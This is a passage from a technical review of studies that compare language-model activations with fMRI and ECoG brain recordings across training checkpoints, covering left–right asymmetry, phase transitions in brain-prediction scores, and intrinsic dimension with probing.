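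Responses agree somewhat better between participants in the left hemisphere. In the 2024 study, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier divided each voxel's score by this agreement, and the asymmetry still grew with model size. It did not grow most in the regions where the left had the larger advantage in agreement. Signal quality is also a poor fit for the reversal in Pythia-6.9B, because multiplying the left-hemisphere scores by a constant can't turn a right-hemisphere advantage into a left-hemisphere one.

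The hemispheres also process sound differently. According to *Music and Language in the Human Brain*, activity on the left depends more on the timing of sounds and activity on the right more on pitch. *Enhanced Time‐Locked Decoding for Spoken Words but Not Environmental Sounds* found that recordings tracked the loudness contour of spoken words better than that of other sounds, but only in left temporal regions. A language model receives text, so sound can affect its score only through text properties that correlate with sound, such as word length. A fixed difference of this kind would shift the asymmetry by the same amount at every checkpoint. It would change the date only if the model learned to represent the relevant property better during training.

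Word meaning could also remain after the subtraction if the left hemisphere responds to it more strongly than the right, so subtraction alone can't show that what remains is grammar.

### One average listener, ten checkpoints

The recordings come from 49 English speakers who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for about 99 minutes in an fMRI scanner. The audiobook had nine parts, or runs, of roughly equal length. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier aligned the 49 brains and averaged their responses at every moment to create one "average subject" with a much stronger signal than any individual.

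They used a contiguous split, fitting each encoding model on eight runs and testing it on the ninth, and repeated this until every run had served as the test. Eight runs provide only about 2,600 scans for fitting 4,096 weights per voxel, so the result relies heavily on the ridge penalty.

Each voxel's score is the correlation at its best layer. Choosing that layer by the held-out scores inflates the score somewhat. Subtracting the right side's score from the left's removes the inflation only if it is equal on both sides. The number of voxels, at least, is nearly equal. In the 2024 version of the English data, the most reliable quarter had 3,297 voxels on the left and 3,171 on the right.

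The main model was OLMo-2 7B, tested at ten checkpoints from 1 billion to 3,896 billion training tokens, spaced as evenly as possible on a logarithmic scale.

### Which abilities appear at the same time

The asymmetry rose abruptly at around 10 billion tokens. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier ran language and non-language tests on the same ten checkpoints to find out what the model was learning at that point.

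| Test | What the model has to do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence in 67,000 pairs | With the asymmetry |
| Zorro | The same for 44,000 pairs, using words a six-year-old knows | With the asymmetry |
| Acceptability | Write well-formed text | With the asymmetry, between 5 and 13 billion tokens |
| Dyck | Prefer correctly nested brackets | Well before |
| Arithmetic | Prefer 36 × 41 = 1,476 to 36 × 41 = 1,486 | No match |
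| ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K | Answer questions that need knowledge or reasoning | Mostly later |

The arithmetic and Dyck tests use the same format as BLiMP, a choice between two nearly identical strings, so the format can't explain why only the language tests matched.

For the acceptability test, the model continued ten short openings five times each at every checkpoint, and a second language model, trained on human judgements, rated the grammar of each sentence. From the opening "Are you", Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier got "Are you is you your" at 1 billion tokens and "Are you using the new method of the day to help your clients" at the first checkpoint after 5 billion. This test matters because it gives about the same date as BLiMP and Zorro without depending on sentence pairs.

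The bracket test is a weaker control than it looks because swapping two neighbouring brackets can create a pair that never occurs in a correct string, such as an opening curly bracket followed directly by a closing round one. The model may be able to spot such pairs without learning anything about nesting, which could explain why it learns the task so early.

### Comparing midpoints and slopes

To compare the curves numerically, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier fitted an S-shaped function, a sigmoid, to each:

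y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + exp(−β(x − x₀)))

Here x is the logarithm of the number of tokens and y is the asymmetry or a test score. The midpoint x₀ is where the curve has made half of its total rise, and β sets how steep the rise is. Going from 10% to 90% of the rise takes 4.4/β units of x. The fit turns the asymmetry and each test into a point with two coordinates, and the distance between two points measures how different the curves are:

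distance = √((x₀ − x₀′)² + (β − β′)²)

The language tests came out close to the asymmetry by this measure, and the tests of arithmetic, knowledge and reasoning did not.

The midpoint is in effect a half-gain date, so it too is uncertain for a skill that is still improving at the last checkpoint.

The distance also adds two quantities with different units, so which skill is the closer match can depend on the base of the logarithm. Suppose skill A has the same slope as the asymmetry but a midpoint 2.5 times later in tokens. Skill B has the same midpoint as the asymmetry, but its slope differs by 1 when x is a base-10 logarithm. A is then 0.4 away from the asymmetry and B is 1 away. With natural logarithms, A is 0.92 away and B is 0.43 away, so B becomes the closer match. Comparing midpoints and slopes separately would avoid this problem.

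### How finely ten checkpoints can date a change

Ten checkpoints have nine intervals between them. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each has seen more tokens than the last by a factor of

(3,896 / 1)^(1/9) ≈ 2.5

Two abilities that emerge abruptly at 6 and 12 billion tokens would both first appear at the 13-billion checkpoint, and their curves could look identical. A sigmoid can place a midpoint between two checkpoints, but that midpoint is unreliable unless at least one checkpoint falls partway up the rise. The date of "around 10 billion" is best read as somewhere between 5 and 13 billion.

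When Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier split BLiMP into four categories, the asymmetry followed syntax slightly more closely than morphology (the forms of words) or semantics. They take this as a sign that syntax is especially important, but a slight difference in alignment is weak evidence for that when the checkpoints are this far apart.

In *Stage clarifications*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Neelectric lists additional public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B at 9 and 10 billion tokens, both inside the critical interval. For the smaller OLMo-2 1B, allenai's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides a checkpoint about every 2.1 billion tokens up to roughly 78 billion, including four between 5 and 13 billion. Scoring these checkpoints would show whether the asymmetry and grammar rise together, at least in the smaller model.

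### Pythia, French, Chinese and the cerebellum

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier repeated the first experiment with Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, at ten checkpoints from about 30 million to 300 billion tokens. The left-right asymmetry again rose with scores on BLiMP and Zorro, but not with scores on arithmetic or brackets.

The French and Chinese experiments are more informative. They used the same OLMo-2 checkpoints, with recordings from 28 French and 35 Chinese speakers who had heard the book in their own language. OLMo-2's training text is mostly English, so the model learns French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly. The left-right asymmetry also appeared later and grew more slowly in both languages, and it followed scores on the grammar tests more closely than scores on the tests of knowledge and reasoning.

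A general change in the model at 10 billion tokens, such as in how its activations vary, should affect all three languages at once. The delay therefore suggests something the model learns separately for each language. That could still be vocabulary, since a model trained mostly on English also learns French and Chinese words late.

Work on fully trained models supports the role of the training language. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on these recordings. LLaMA-2, trained mostly on English, reached 85% of the noise ceiling for English listeners and 50% for Chinese listeners. Baichuan2, trained mostly on Chinese, reached 59% for English listeners and 85% for Chinese listeners.

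In their last experiment, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier looked at the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain whose language area is on the right. There the asymmetry was reversed, favouring the right side, and it emerged at the same time as formal competence. A scanner that recorded the left side of the head better would not produce this reversal.

The asymmetry also appeared at a similar time whether the analysis used the whole brain, a symmetrical set of voxels with scores corrected for reliability, or standard language regions. The one exception was the whole-brain analysis in Chinese, where it appeared somewhat earlier. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier traced this to an unexplained spike in the least reliable half of the voxels, in areas such as visual and motor cortex.

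### Grammar, word meaning and the average brain

The comparison tests make this result more specific than a correlation between two rising curves. They rule out a simple link with overall progress, because the model kept improving at knowledge and reasoning long after the main rise in asymmetry. But those abilities develop at different times from grammar, so a stronger control would be a non-grammatical ability that also appears between 5 and 13 billion tokens.

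Such abilities probably exist. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found that the attention heads in Pythia that copy the right person's name from earlier in a sentence emerge between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training. Knowledge of less common words might improve in the same period. If the asymmetry matched these abilities as well as it matches BLiMP, it would no longer be specific to grammar.

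Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that only syntax drives brain correlations, citing Kauf and colleagues' results on word meaning. They suggest testing how the sentence changes used in that work affect the left-right asymmetry. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* adds to the doubt about how much of the match with the brain reflects sentence structure.

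The 2024 study also found evidence linking the asymmetry to meaning. The asymmetry grew most with model size around the left angular gyrus, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier link to semantics. It did not grow significantly in BA44, a frontal area often associated with syntax. These results don't contradict the 2026 study, because growth with model size and growth during training may have different causes. A map of where the asymmetry appears during OLMo-2's training would help compare the two, but the 2026 study reports only averages over large sets of voxels.

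Averaging over participants is another limitation, because we can't tell from an average subject how many people have the effect. Averaging also blurs language areas whose positions differ between people, and if those positions vary less on the left, this would itself favour the left. However, averaging raises the correlations considerably. For single participants in the same English data, Guo and colleagues report about 0.21 for LLaMA-2, under a ceiling of 0.25. Without the gain from averaging, a difference of 0.02 might be too small to follow through training. In 2024, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier checked five individuals and found that asymmetry increased significantly with model size in three of them across the whole brain, and in four when they used only the best-predicted voxels. They did not report individual curves over training.

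The study's main limitation for checking probe dates is that it used no probes. BLiMP, Zorro and the acceptability test all measure the model's grammatical behaviour, and the asymmetry rises with that behaviour. In Pythia-410M, however, probes could detect agreement well before it affected the model's choices. Running probes on the same OLMo-2 checkpoints would show whether there is a similar gap between the probe dates and the rise in asymmetry.

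## Brain prediction, probes and benchmarks in one study of four models

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) ran probes and brain prediction on the same OLMo-2 checkpoints, although their probes did not test grammar. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model's activations predict brain responses, how strongly the activations reflect the right answers to exam questions, and how many of those questions the model gets right. Their most surprising result is that the brain-prediction score falls for a long stretch in the middle of training. If this score can fall while a model is still learning, it is harder to use as a check on when features emerge.

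The study is a preprint. As of December 2025, Nakagi and colleagues had last revised it on 29 March of that year. No one seems to have published a reply, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, who worked with the same OLMo-2 model a year later, do not cite it.

### Films, written descriptions and four models

Six native Japanese speakers watched 8.3 hours of films and television in an fMRI scanner that recorded activity across the whole brain once a second. Eight of the nine titles were foreign productions dubbed into Japanese. The team held out the last part of each title for testing (7,737 seconds in all) and fitted the encoding models on the other 22,262 seconds. The split is contiguous, but the same characters and settings appear in both the training and test data.

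Annotators described the background story of each scene at five-second intervals, and Nakagi and colleagues gave the language models these descriptions, in Japanese or in English translation. They averaged the models' activations over all tokens and annotators, then used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response 8 to 10 seconds later. The dataset also includes transcripts of the dialogue, but the team didn't use them in the main analysis or the control.

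This choice limits what the brain score can show. Suppose an annotator writes "The detectives suspect the driver" during a silent shot of a car. The model may represent "detectives" as plural, but the participants never heard the sentence, so their brain responses can't depend on its grammar. Grammar can affect the score only indirectly, by helping the model represent what is happening in the scene. So the second step of the argument for a brain check, that brain responses depend on the feature, fails for the grammar of the descriptions. The score could still help date when a model starts to represent what a scene is about.

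All four models have 32 layers of width 4,096 and about 7 billion parameters. The last column below is calculated from the team's list of checkpoints.

| Model | Main training languages | Checkpoints | Tokens (billions) | Checkpoints up to 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | English | 28 | 1–3,896 | 4 |
| OLMo-0724 | English | 23 | 4–2,724 | 2 |
| LLM-jp | Japanese and English | 27 | 0.004–1,258 | 12 |
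| Amber (control) | English | 18 | 3.5–1,259 | 2 |

Only LLM-jp has checkpoints from before 1 billion tokens. It has eight, but its developers had not released any of its intermediate checkpoints when the preprint appeared. In Pythia, the brain score was already rising by 1 billion tokens, so the OLMo and Amber checkpoints may miss the start of the rise.

### Predicting neurons from exam answers

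Nakagi and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a label, as the encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* does, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the label from the activations. Their labels are the correct answers to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) and HellaSwag (likely continuations of a scene). Each prompt contains five solved examples and a new question. The model has to reply with the letter of the correct choice or, for CommonsenseQA, its number.

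The team recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Let Y be a table with one row per question and one column per choice, with a 1 for the right choice and 0 elsewhere. Each row of Y contains a single 1, so the ridge formula reduces to a simple fraction. A neuron's weight for choice A is

b_A = (sum of activations on questions with answer A) / (number of such questions + λ)

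For each neuron, the probe predicts the same activation for every held-out question with answer A, whatever the question is about. This prediction is the neuron's average activation on the training questions with answer A, shrunk towards zero. The probe score is the correlation between predicted and measured activations, averaged over all neurons in the layer.

The score therefore shows how much a neuron's activation depends on which choice is right. It can be used to find when information about the answer appears during training, but not when a linguistic feature such as number or part of speech does. One advantage of the probe is that it has only four or five weights per neuron, so it has very little capacity to memorise.

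The probe score is also closely tied to the exam score. To write "A", the model's late layers must differ in some way from when it writes "B". Imagine a neuron whose activation is 1 when the model is about to answer A and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are four equally common answers, the model is right with probability p, and its errors are spread evenly. The correlation between this neuron and the right answer is then

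r = (4p − 1) / 3

r is 0 when the model guesses (p = 0.25), 0.2 when it gets 40% of the questions right, and about 0.47 when it gets 60% right. The probe score of a neuron that only prepares the output therefore rises whenever the exam score improves. We should expect the two scores to rise together in late layers, so a joint rise there is weak evidence of any further change inside the model.

The correlations between benchmarks fit this explanation. In layer 25 of OLMo-2, the neurons' probe scores on MMLU and ARC correlate at 0.864, but those on MMLU and CommonsenseQA correlate at only 0.029. Answers to MMLU and ARC are letters, while answers to CommonsenseQA are numbers. HellaSwag answers are also letters, and its scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU and ARC. Nakagi and colleagues mention answer format as one possible reason for such differences, along with the abilities each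 benchmark requires.

### A rise, a fall and a slight recovery

The brain score and the exam score both rise sharply between about 1 and 10 billion tokens. Nakagi and colleagues take this to mean that the models have begun to follow the task instructions. This is plausible because an answer counts only if it exactly matches the right letter or number, so a model can go from zero to 25% just by learning to guess one of four letters. But the prompt includes five solved examples, so the model could also learn to copy their format without understanding the instruction.

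Between about 10 and 300 billion training tokens, the exam score stalls and the brain score falls. The team calls this "Brain Detachment and Stagnation". After that, the exam and probe scores rise sharply, and the brain score rises slightly.

The early rise can't be attributed to instruction following alone, because OLMo-2 also learns to write grammatical text at around 10 billion tokens. Either change could accompany a better representation of the scene descriptions. In Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's tests, scores on ARC and HellaSwag rose mostly later, which suggests that the early rise in Nakagi and colleagues' exam scores reflects answer format more than knowledge.

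Nakagi and colleagues also report that the transitions happen at the same times in different models, but they chose checkpoints with similar token counts in all four. In OLMo-2, one checkpoint is at 302 billion tokens and the next is at about 629 billion, and the other models have nearly the same gap. If one model changed at 350 billion tokens and another at 600 billion, the changes would appear to happen at the same time.

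The team's interpretation of the fall has varied. *Triple-Phase Transition*, a Japanese conference paper from March 2025, placed it between about 10 and 100 billion tokens and called it a period of "brain specialisation". The average score fell, but the model afterwards predicted parts of the precuneus (an area on the inner surface of the brain) and of the higher visual cortex better. The team suggested that the activations had changed from general representations, which weakly predict much of the brain, to more specific ones that match fewer regions. That result came from one participant, and the team called for a check in all six.

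### Descriptions in a language the model barely learned

The team found the three-part pattern in LLM-jp with both Japanese and English descriptions. In OLMo-2 and OLMo-0724, the pattern appeared with English descriptions but not Japanese ones. It did not appear with Chinese descriptions in OLMo-2 either.

This comparison uses the same brain recordings and scenes and changes only the language of the descriptions. The participants followed the films in Japanese, but the pattern in OLMo-2 appeared with English descriptions and not with Japanese ones. The pattern must therefore depend on what the model can do with its input, because a peculiarity of the films or the scanner would affect both languages. Guo and colleagues also found that training language matters, but their comparison changed the listeners as well as the language.

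The missing pattern seems to conflict with Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier's results for French and Chinese, where the left-right difference appeared after a delay. The choice of layer may explain the conflict. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used the best layer for each voxel, whereas Nakagi and colleagues looked at layer 25 and, for Japanese, the layers next to it. Guo and colleagues found that the best layer for brain prediction shifts between languages, and that the number of tokens per word accounts for about 60% of the shift. OLMo-2 might therefore show a similar pattern for Japanese or Chinese input in a layer that Nakagi and colleagues did not examine. The two studies also used different measures, and a left-right difference can grow even when the whole-brain average does not.

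### How far the pattern holds

Nakagi and colleagues chose layer 25 for OLMo-2 and LLM-jp and layer 30 for OLMo-0724 because these layers changed most between checkpoints and showed all three transitions. Choosing layers this way guarantees a clear pattern in the main figure, and the appendices show which other layers have the same pattern. To get the exam score, the team fed each layer's activations directly into the model's output step and checked which answer it produced.

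| Model | Brain score rises, then falls | Probe score rises late | Exam score changes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 20–28 | 19–32 | 22–32 | 22–28 |
| OLMo-0724 | 30–32 | 25–32 | 28–32 | 30–32 |
| LLM-jp | 15–28 | 19–32 | 20–32 | 20–28 |

The rise and fall in brain score appears in 9 of OLMo-2's 32 layers, 14 of LLM-jp's and only 3 of OLMo-0724's. These are in a band of later layers, and brain scores in the rest of the model may change differently. If information about the scene moved from late layers to middle ones during training, the brain score at layer 25 would fall even though the model had lost none of it.

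The main figure also shows only one participant, but the appendices give curves for all six, and the team reports similar results for each. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one unusual brain. However, because all six participants watched the same films, their encoding analyses use the same model activations. Any oddity of layer 25 at a particular checkpoint would appear in all six curves, so the agreement between participants is weak evidence that the pattern holds for the whole model.

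Averaging over the whole brain hides differences between regions. If 90% of voxels lose 0.01 in correlation and 10% gain 0.03 (invented figures), the average falls by 0.006, even though the voxels that gained may be the ones that matter for the feature being studied. Similarly, in the real data, some voxels in the temporal cortex improve while the average falls.

Nakagi and colleagues also examined three larger regions, chosen partly because the pattern was visible there. The early rise was sharp in all three, but even with this selection, the later changes, including the fall, were modest or confined to small areas. The timing of the pattern also varied between participants. The team tested whether individual voxels were predictable above chance, but reported no test of whether the average score fell.

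OLMo-2's brain score follows a similar course when the text is the dataset's second-by-second description, in English, of the objects on screen. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the model following a story. It could reflect how well the model represents what is visible, since the participants were watching a screen and the early gains included the occipital cortex, where the brain processes vision. None of the regressions includes a baseline such as static word vectors, which would capture much of the information in a list of objects.

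In Amber, the team found a transition in the brain score around layer 22, but the model never got beyond answering exam questions in the right format. Its late rise in probe score was also weaker, as expected from the link between exam and probe scores.

### Other studies of the same stretch of training

Pythia's checkpoints cover the whole period in which Nakagi and colleagues saw OLMo-2's brain score fall. AlKhamissi and colleagues found mostly a plateau over that period. Duan, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network*, scored Pythia-410M at 31 checkpoints on three fMRI datasets. The average brain score had completed half of its rise by around 4 billion tokens and levelled off only near 100 billion, so it was still rising through much of the period in which OLMo-2's fell.

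In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed four Pythia models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters at 19 checkpoints, using the Tuckute recordings. Brain scores rose over training in all the language regions they examined. The rise came early in training in the temporal lobe and later in frontal areas.

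These studies differ from Nakagi and colleagues' work in several ways. Their Pythia models are mostly smaller, their scores cover language regions, and their models received the same text that the participants read or heard. Duan and colleagues also chose the best layer separately at each checkpoint, which would hide information moving between layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues averaged over fixed groups of layers and still saw a rise.

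The closest parallel is *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which compared Pythia models' activations on captions of photographs with the brain responses of people looking at those photographs. The comparison used centred kernel alignment, a relative of RSA that fits no weights. In the middle layers, the similarity rose and then declined moderately. In both studies that found a decline, the model read descriptions of what the participants saw. Two studies are too few to establish that this caused the decline, but repeating Nakagi and colleagues' analysis with the speech transcripts from the same dataset would test that explanation.

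### What the fall counts against

Nakagi and colleagues did not probe any language features, so the fall is not evidence against the dates that probes give for when such features emerge. Their exam-answer probe doesn't conflict with the brain score either, because it measures information about which choice is right, and there is no reason why brain responses to a film should depend on that.

The result is a stronger objection to using a whole-brain average from one late layer as a reference. Bayazit and colleagues found that some grammatical features become important late in Pythia-1B's training. If such a feature improved brain prediction slightly while other changes in the layer reduced it more, the average would still fall. Researchers would be wrong to treat that fall as evidence against the estimated date of the feature's emergence.

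Nakagi and colleagues also found that the brain score hardly changed around 300 billion training tokens, although OLMo-2's activations at layer 25 differed considerably before and after that point. A feature that emerged during this change might therefore not visibly affect the average score. Intrinsic dimension followed the brain score through its early rise and fall, but less closely afterwards.

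These results don't rule out a measure based on heard words, a specific brain region and all layers. The cause of the fall is unclear. Late layers help prepare the next token, so as they get better at this, averaging their activations over a description may give a mixture of guesses about upcoming words and less information about the scene.

Researchers could test this explanation by training a probe on the same averaged activations to predict something about the scene's content, such as whether it takes place indoors. If the probe's accuracy fell at layer 25 between 10 and 300 billion training tokens and rose in earlier layers, both the probe and the brain score would suggest that the model had changed where it represents this information. If accuracy at layer 25 stayed level, the drop in brain prediction would have to come from something other than the property the probe predicts.

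## Probes, dimension and brain prediction across layers and training

Nakagi and colleagues probed for exam answers, so their study could not show whether the brain score follows any feature of language. Cheng and colleagues probed for language features and compared the results with brain scores layer by layer. They argue that a layer predicts brain responses well when it contains abstract information about a text's meaning, and that intrinsic dimension can be used to identify such layers. If they are right, a rise in the brain score during training could help show when a model starts to represent meaning.

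### Estimating intrinsic dimension

Points along a coiled wire have a linear dimension of 3, because the coil extends in three directions, and an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any of them. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in language models. The linear dimension of the activations grew in proportion to the model's width and reached the thousands, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens at every width.

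Their estimator relies on distances between neighbours. For each text in a large sample, the researcher takes a layer's activations at the last token and finds the distance to the nearest other text, r₁, and to the second nearest, r₂. In a space with few dimensions, the second neighbour is often much farther away than the first. In a space with many, the two are nearly equally far, because the room available grows so quickly with distance. If the texts are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds any value m with probability m^(−I), where I is the intrinsic dimension. Half of the ratios should therefore exceed 2^(1/I), which is 1.41 for I = 2 but only 1.014 for I = 50. The value of I that best fits N texts is

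I = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

For example, four texts with invented ratios of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.20 give 4/0.346, or about 11.6.

The distances to the two nearest neighbours may mostly reflect noise, so Cheng and colleagues used an extension called GRIDE, which compares the distances to the 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours. If k is too large, the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate. They tried values of k from 1 to 4,096 and chose by eye a value around which the estimate hardly changed.

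*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) links intrinsic dimension to language. In five models of about 7 billion parameters, dimension peaked in the intermediate layers on normal text. It stayed low on shuffled words, and untrained models had no peak. But intrinsic dimension is a single number for a whole layer, so it can't identify which features produce a peak.

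### Nine models and five probes

Cheng and colleagues tested three Pythia models, three OPT models and three speech models, which take audio as input. They scored the models on how well they predicted fMRI and ECoG recordings of podcast listeners. The published version of the study has three fMRI participants, one more than the preprint. The team measured each layer's dimension on 10,000 random 20-word excerpts from Pythia's training text rather than on the podcast stories, so that it would describe how the layer handles text in general.

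For the language models, the team trained linear probes on five tasks from SentEval, a standard collection of sentence tests. Each probe had 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

| Task | What the probe has to decide | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | Whether the sentence is short, medium or long | Surface |
| Word Content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Surface |
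| Bigram Shift | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | Higher-order |
| Odd Man Out | Whether a random noun has replaced the original one | Higher-order |
| Coordination Inversion | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | Higher-order |

Accuracy on the higher-order tasks peaked near the layers with the highest dimension, and these layers also predicted brain responses best. Accuracy on the surface tasks fell from earlier to later layers. The table below gives the best layers and shows how closely dimension and next-word error follow the fMRI score across each model's layers.

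| Model (layers) | Highest dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG | Correlation of fMRI score with dimension | Correlation of fMRI score with next-word error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (12) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-410M (24) | 12 | 12 | 11 | 0.91 | −0.39 |
| Pythia-6.9B (32) | 13 | 14 | 11 | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| OPT-125M (12) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.90 | −0.62 |
| OPT-1.3B (24) | 15 | 17 | 15 | 0.82 | −0.82 |
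| OPT-13B (40) | 25 | 29 | 24 | 0.85 | −0.83 |
| WavLM-base-plus (12) | 9 | 10 | 7 | −0.14 | 0.85 |
| WavLM-large (24) | 20 | 19 | 22 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Whisper-large encoder (32) | 30 | 32 | 31 | 0.97 | −0.98 |

The match between layers is close, but the probes are weak evidence about meaning compared with what the team implies by calling the higher-order tasks "semantic". One of the three tasks, Bigram Shift, tests word order. All three also involve detecting whether a sentence has been altered, and altered sentences tend to contain improbable words. A layer that encoded how surprising the recent words were might do well on all three without representing what the sentence means.

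Readability also doesn't explain why late layers predict the brain less well. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues ran the same five tasks with small multi-layer probes, and accuracy on the higher-order tasks mostly stayed high after the dimension peak. Late layers still contained the information, but it may have accounted for less of the variance in their activations, which would make it harder for an encoding model to use.

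The relationship between dimension and brain score also varies across the brain. In OPT-1.3B, it was strongest in the voxels that the model predicted best, mainly in frontal and temporal language areas. Voxels near the primary auditory cortex were an exception, because the model predicted them fairly well, but not best from its high-dimensional layers. Text activations can probably predict these voxels through simpler properties, such as the length and timing of words.

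### The dispute over next-word prediction

Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction, and other researchers have proposed that brains and language models both learn by predicting what comes next and correcting their errors. Antonello and Huth argued in 2022 that neither idea is needed to explain why language models predict brain responses, because any system that learns rich, general features of language would do so.

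Cheng and colleagues tested the prediction account by measuring how well the next word could be read from each layer. In the language models, the error fell steadily up to the last layer, whereas the best layer for brain prediction was 40% to 70% of the way through. They then predicted the fMRI score from dimension and next-word error together. A layer with a dimension one standard deviation higher had a brain score 0.63 standard deviations higher, and next-word error did not improve the prediction. For ECoG, the effect of dimension was 0.97. Layers with more next-word error also had higher ECoG scores, with an effect of 0.26, which is the opposite of what the prediction account implies.

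The results for individual models are less uniform. In the two larger OPT models and in Whisper, next-word error follows the fMRI score about as closely as dimension does. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, so a model with 32 layers provides far fewer than 32 independent comparisons.

Together, these results are evidence against the idea that a layer predicts the brain because it contains a guess about the next word. Training on next-word prediction may still be what makes a language model learn the useful features, and Cheng and colleagues accept that the later layers use these features for prediction. Whisper provides better evidence on the role of training, because it learned to transcribe speech yet shows the same link between dimension and brain score.

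### Eight checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B

Cheng and colleagues followed training through eight checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) to step 143,000 (300 billion). Dimension and brain score both grew and came to peak in nearly the same layers. Across all layers and checkpoints, dimension correlated with the fMRI score at 0.96 and with the ECoG score at 0.64. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) had earlier reported a correlation of 0.94 for fMRI, using nine checkpoints of the same model.

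The 2024 study used no linguistic probes, and the 2026 study reports SentEval probe results only for finished models. The 2026 study shows that probe and brain scores are highest in similar layers after training, but not that they rise at the same time during training.

The correlation of 0.96 can't establish timing, even for dimension, because it combines data from different layers and checkpoints. Suppose a model has two layers and three checkpoints, with these invented values.

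| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, first layer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dimension, middle layer | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Brain score, first layer | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Brain score, middle layer | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In the middle layer, dimension rises between the first two checkpoints, but the brain score rises between the last two. The correlation between them over all six pairs is still 0.98 (0.95 on ranks), because both are higher in the middle layer than in the first layer at every checkpoint.

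The series of checkpoints that Cheng and colleagues used also starts late, right when dimension changes abruptly. Lee and colleagues found this change at around step 1,000 in three Pythia models, including the 6.9B one, as scores on a set of language and reasoning benchmarks began to rise. In Pythia-410M, subject–verb agreement had already become readable by then, and AlKhamissi and colleagues saw the average brain score start to rise at step 64.

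To estimate dimension, the team chose k separately for each checkpoint: 16 at steps 1,000 and 2,000, 64 at step 4,000, 32 at the next three checkpoints and 16 at the last two. Some of the apparent change in dimension could come from these switches. Halving or doubling k made little difference in most finished models, but the team does not report this check for the earlier checkpoints. The results also depend on the type of dimension. The participation ratio, a linear measure, had a correlation of −0.05 with the fMRI score across the layers of the finished Pythia-6.9B. In OLMo-2, Nakagi and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension followed the brain score less closely later in training.

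The missing comparison is feasible because Pythia's checkpoints are public and the five probes take little compute to train. A researcher could run the probes on the middle layers from step 64 onwards and use the same rule to date the probe curves and the brain score. Sentence Length would be a useful control because untrained models already encode length. If the brain score rose with Bigram Shift but not with Sentence Length, that would support the date for word order, unless better information about individual words could also explain the rise.

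### Tuning a speech model on brain responses

Comparisons between layers are correlational, so Cheng and colleagues also intervened on a model. They trained a separate copy of WavLM-base-plus for each participant, up to the ninth layer, to predict fMRI responses. This tuning improved the copies' predictions of brain responses and increased their dimension and semantic content. The increase in dimension was a new result, while Vattikonda and colleagues and Moussa and colleagues had already found in 2025 that such tuning increases semantic content.

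The experiment shows that training on brain responses is enough to raise both quantities in this model. It doesn't show that the added semantic content caused the better brain score, since the tuning could have changed many other things in the activations. "Semantic content" here means only how well a ridge regression can recover the GloVe vector of the word being spoken, so a model could improve on this measure by representing single words better, with no gain in grammar or sentence meaning. WavLM-base-plus was the only model in which dimension did not follow the fMRI score across layers, and its score depended largely on the auditory cortex, so it may have had unusual room to improve.

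In a control experiment, the team trained the same layer of WavLM-base-plus to match the activations of Llama-3-8B, a language model, for the same input. Brain score and semantic content rose again, but dimension did not.

### Random features with high dimension

The team also tested whether high dimension alone is enough to predict brain responses. It gave each word a random list of numbers and passed it through fixed random functions to produce 128 to 2,048 features. These features contain no information about which words have similar meanings. The fMRI score rose with their intrinsic dimension but levelled off at about 0.04 once the dimension passed 150. The best model layers scored above 0.1 with a lower dimension.

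High dimension is clearly not sufficient for a high brain score. Cheng and colleagues call it necessary, but they also describe it as a by-product of learning rich features, and the Llama experiment fits the by-product description better. A jump in dimension at some checkpoint therefore can't replace a rise in the brain score for dating when language features emerge.

The gap between 0.04 and 0.1 is weaker evidence for abstract meaning. Static word vectors place words with similar meanings close together, so they would probably beat random features too. The team did not include such vectors in its regressions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from anything beyond single words.

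### A study that found no match

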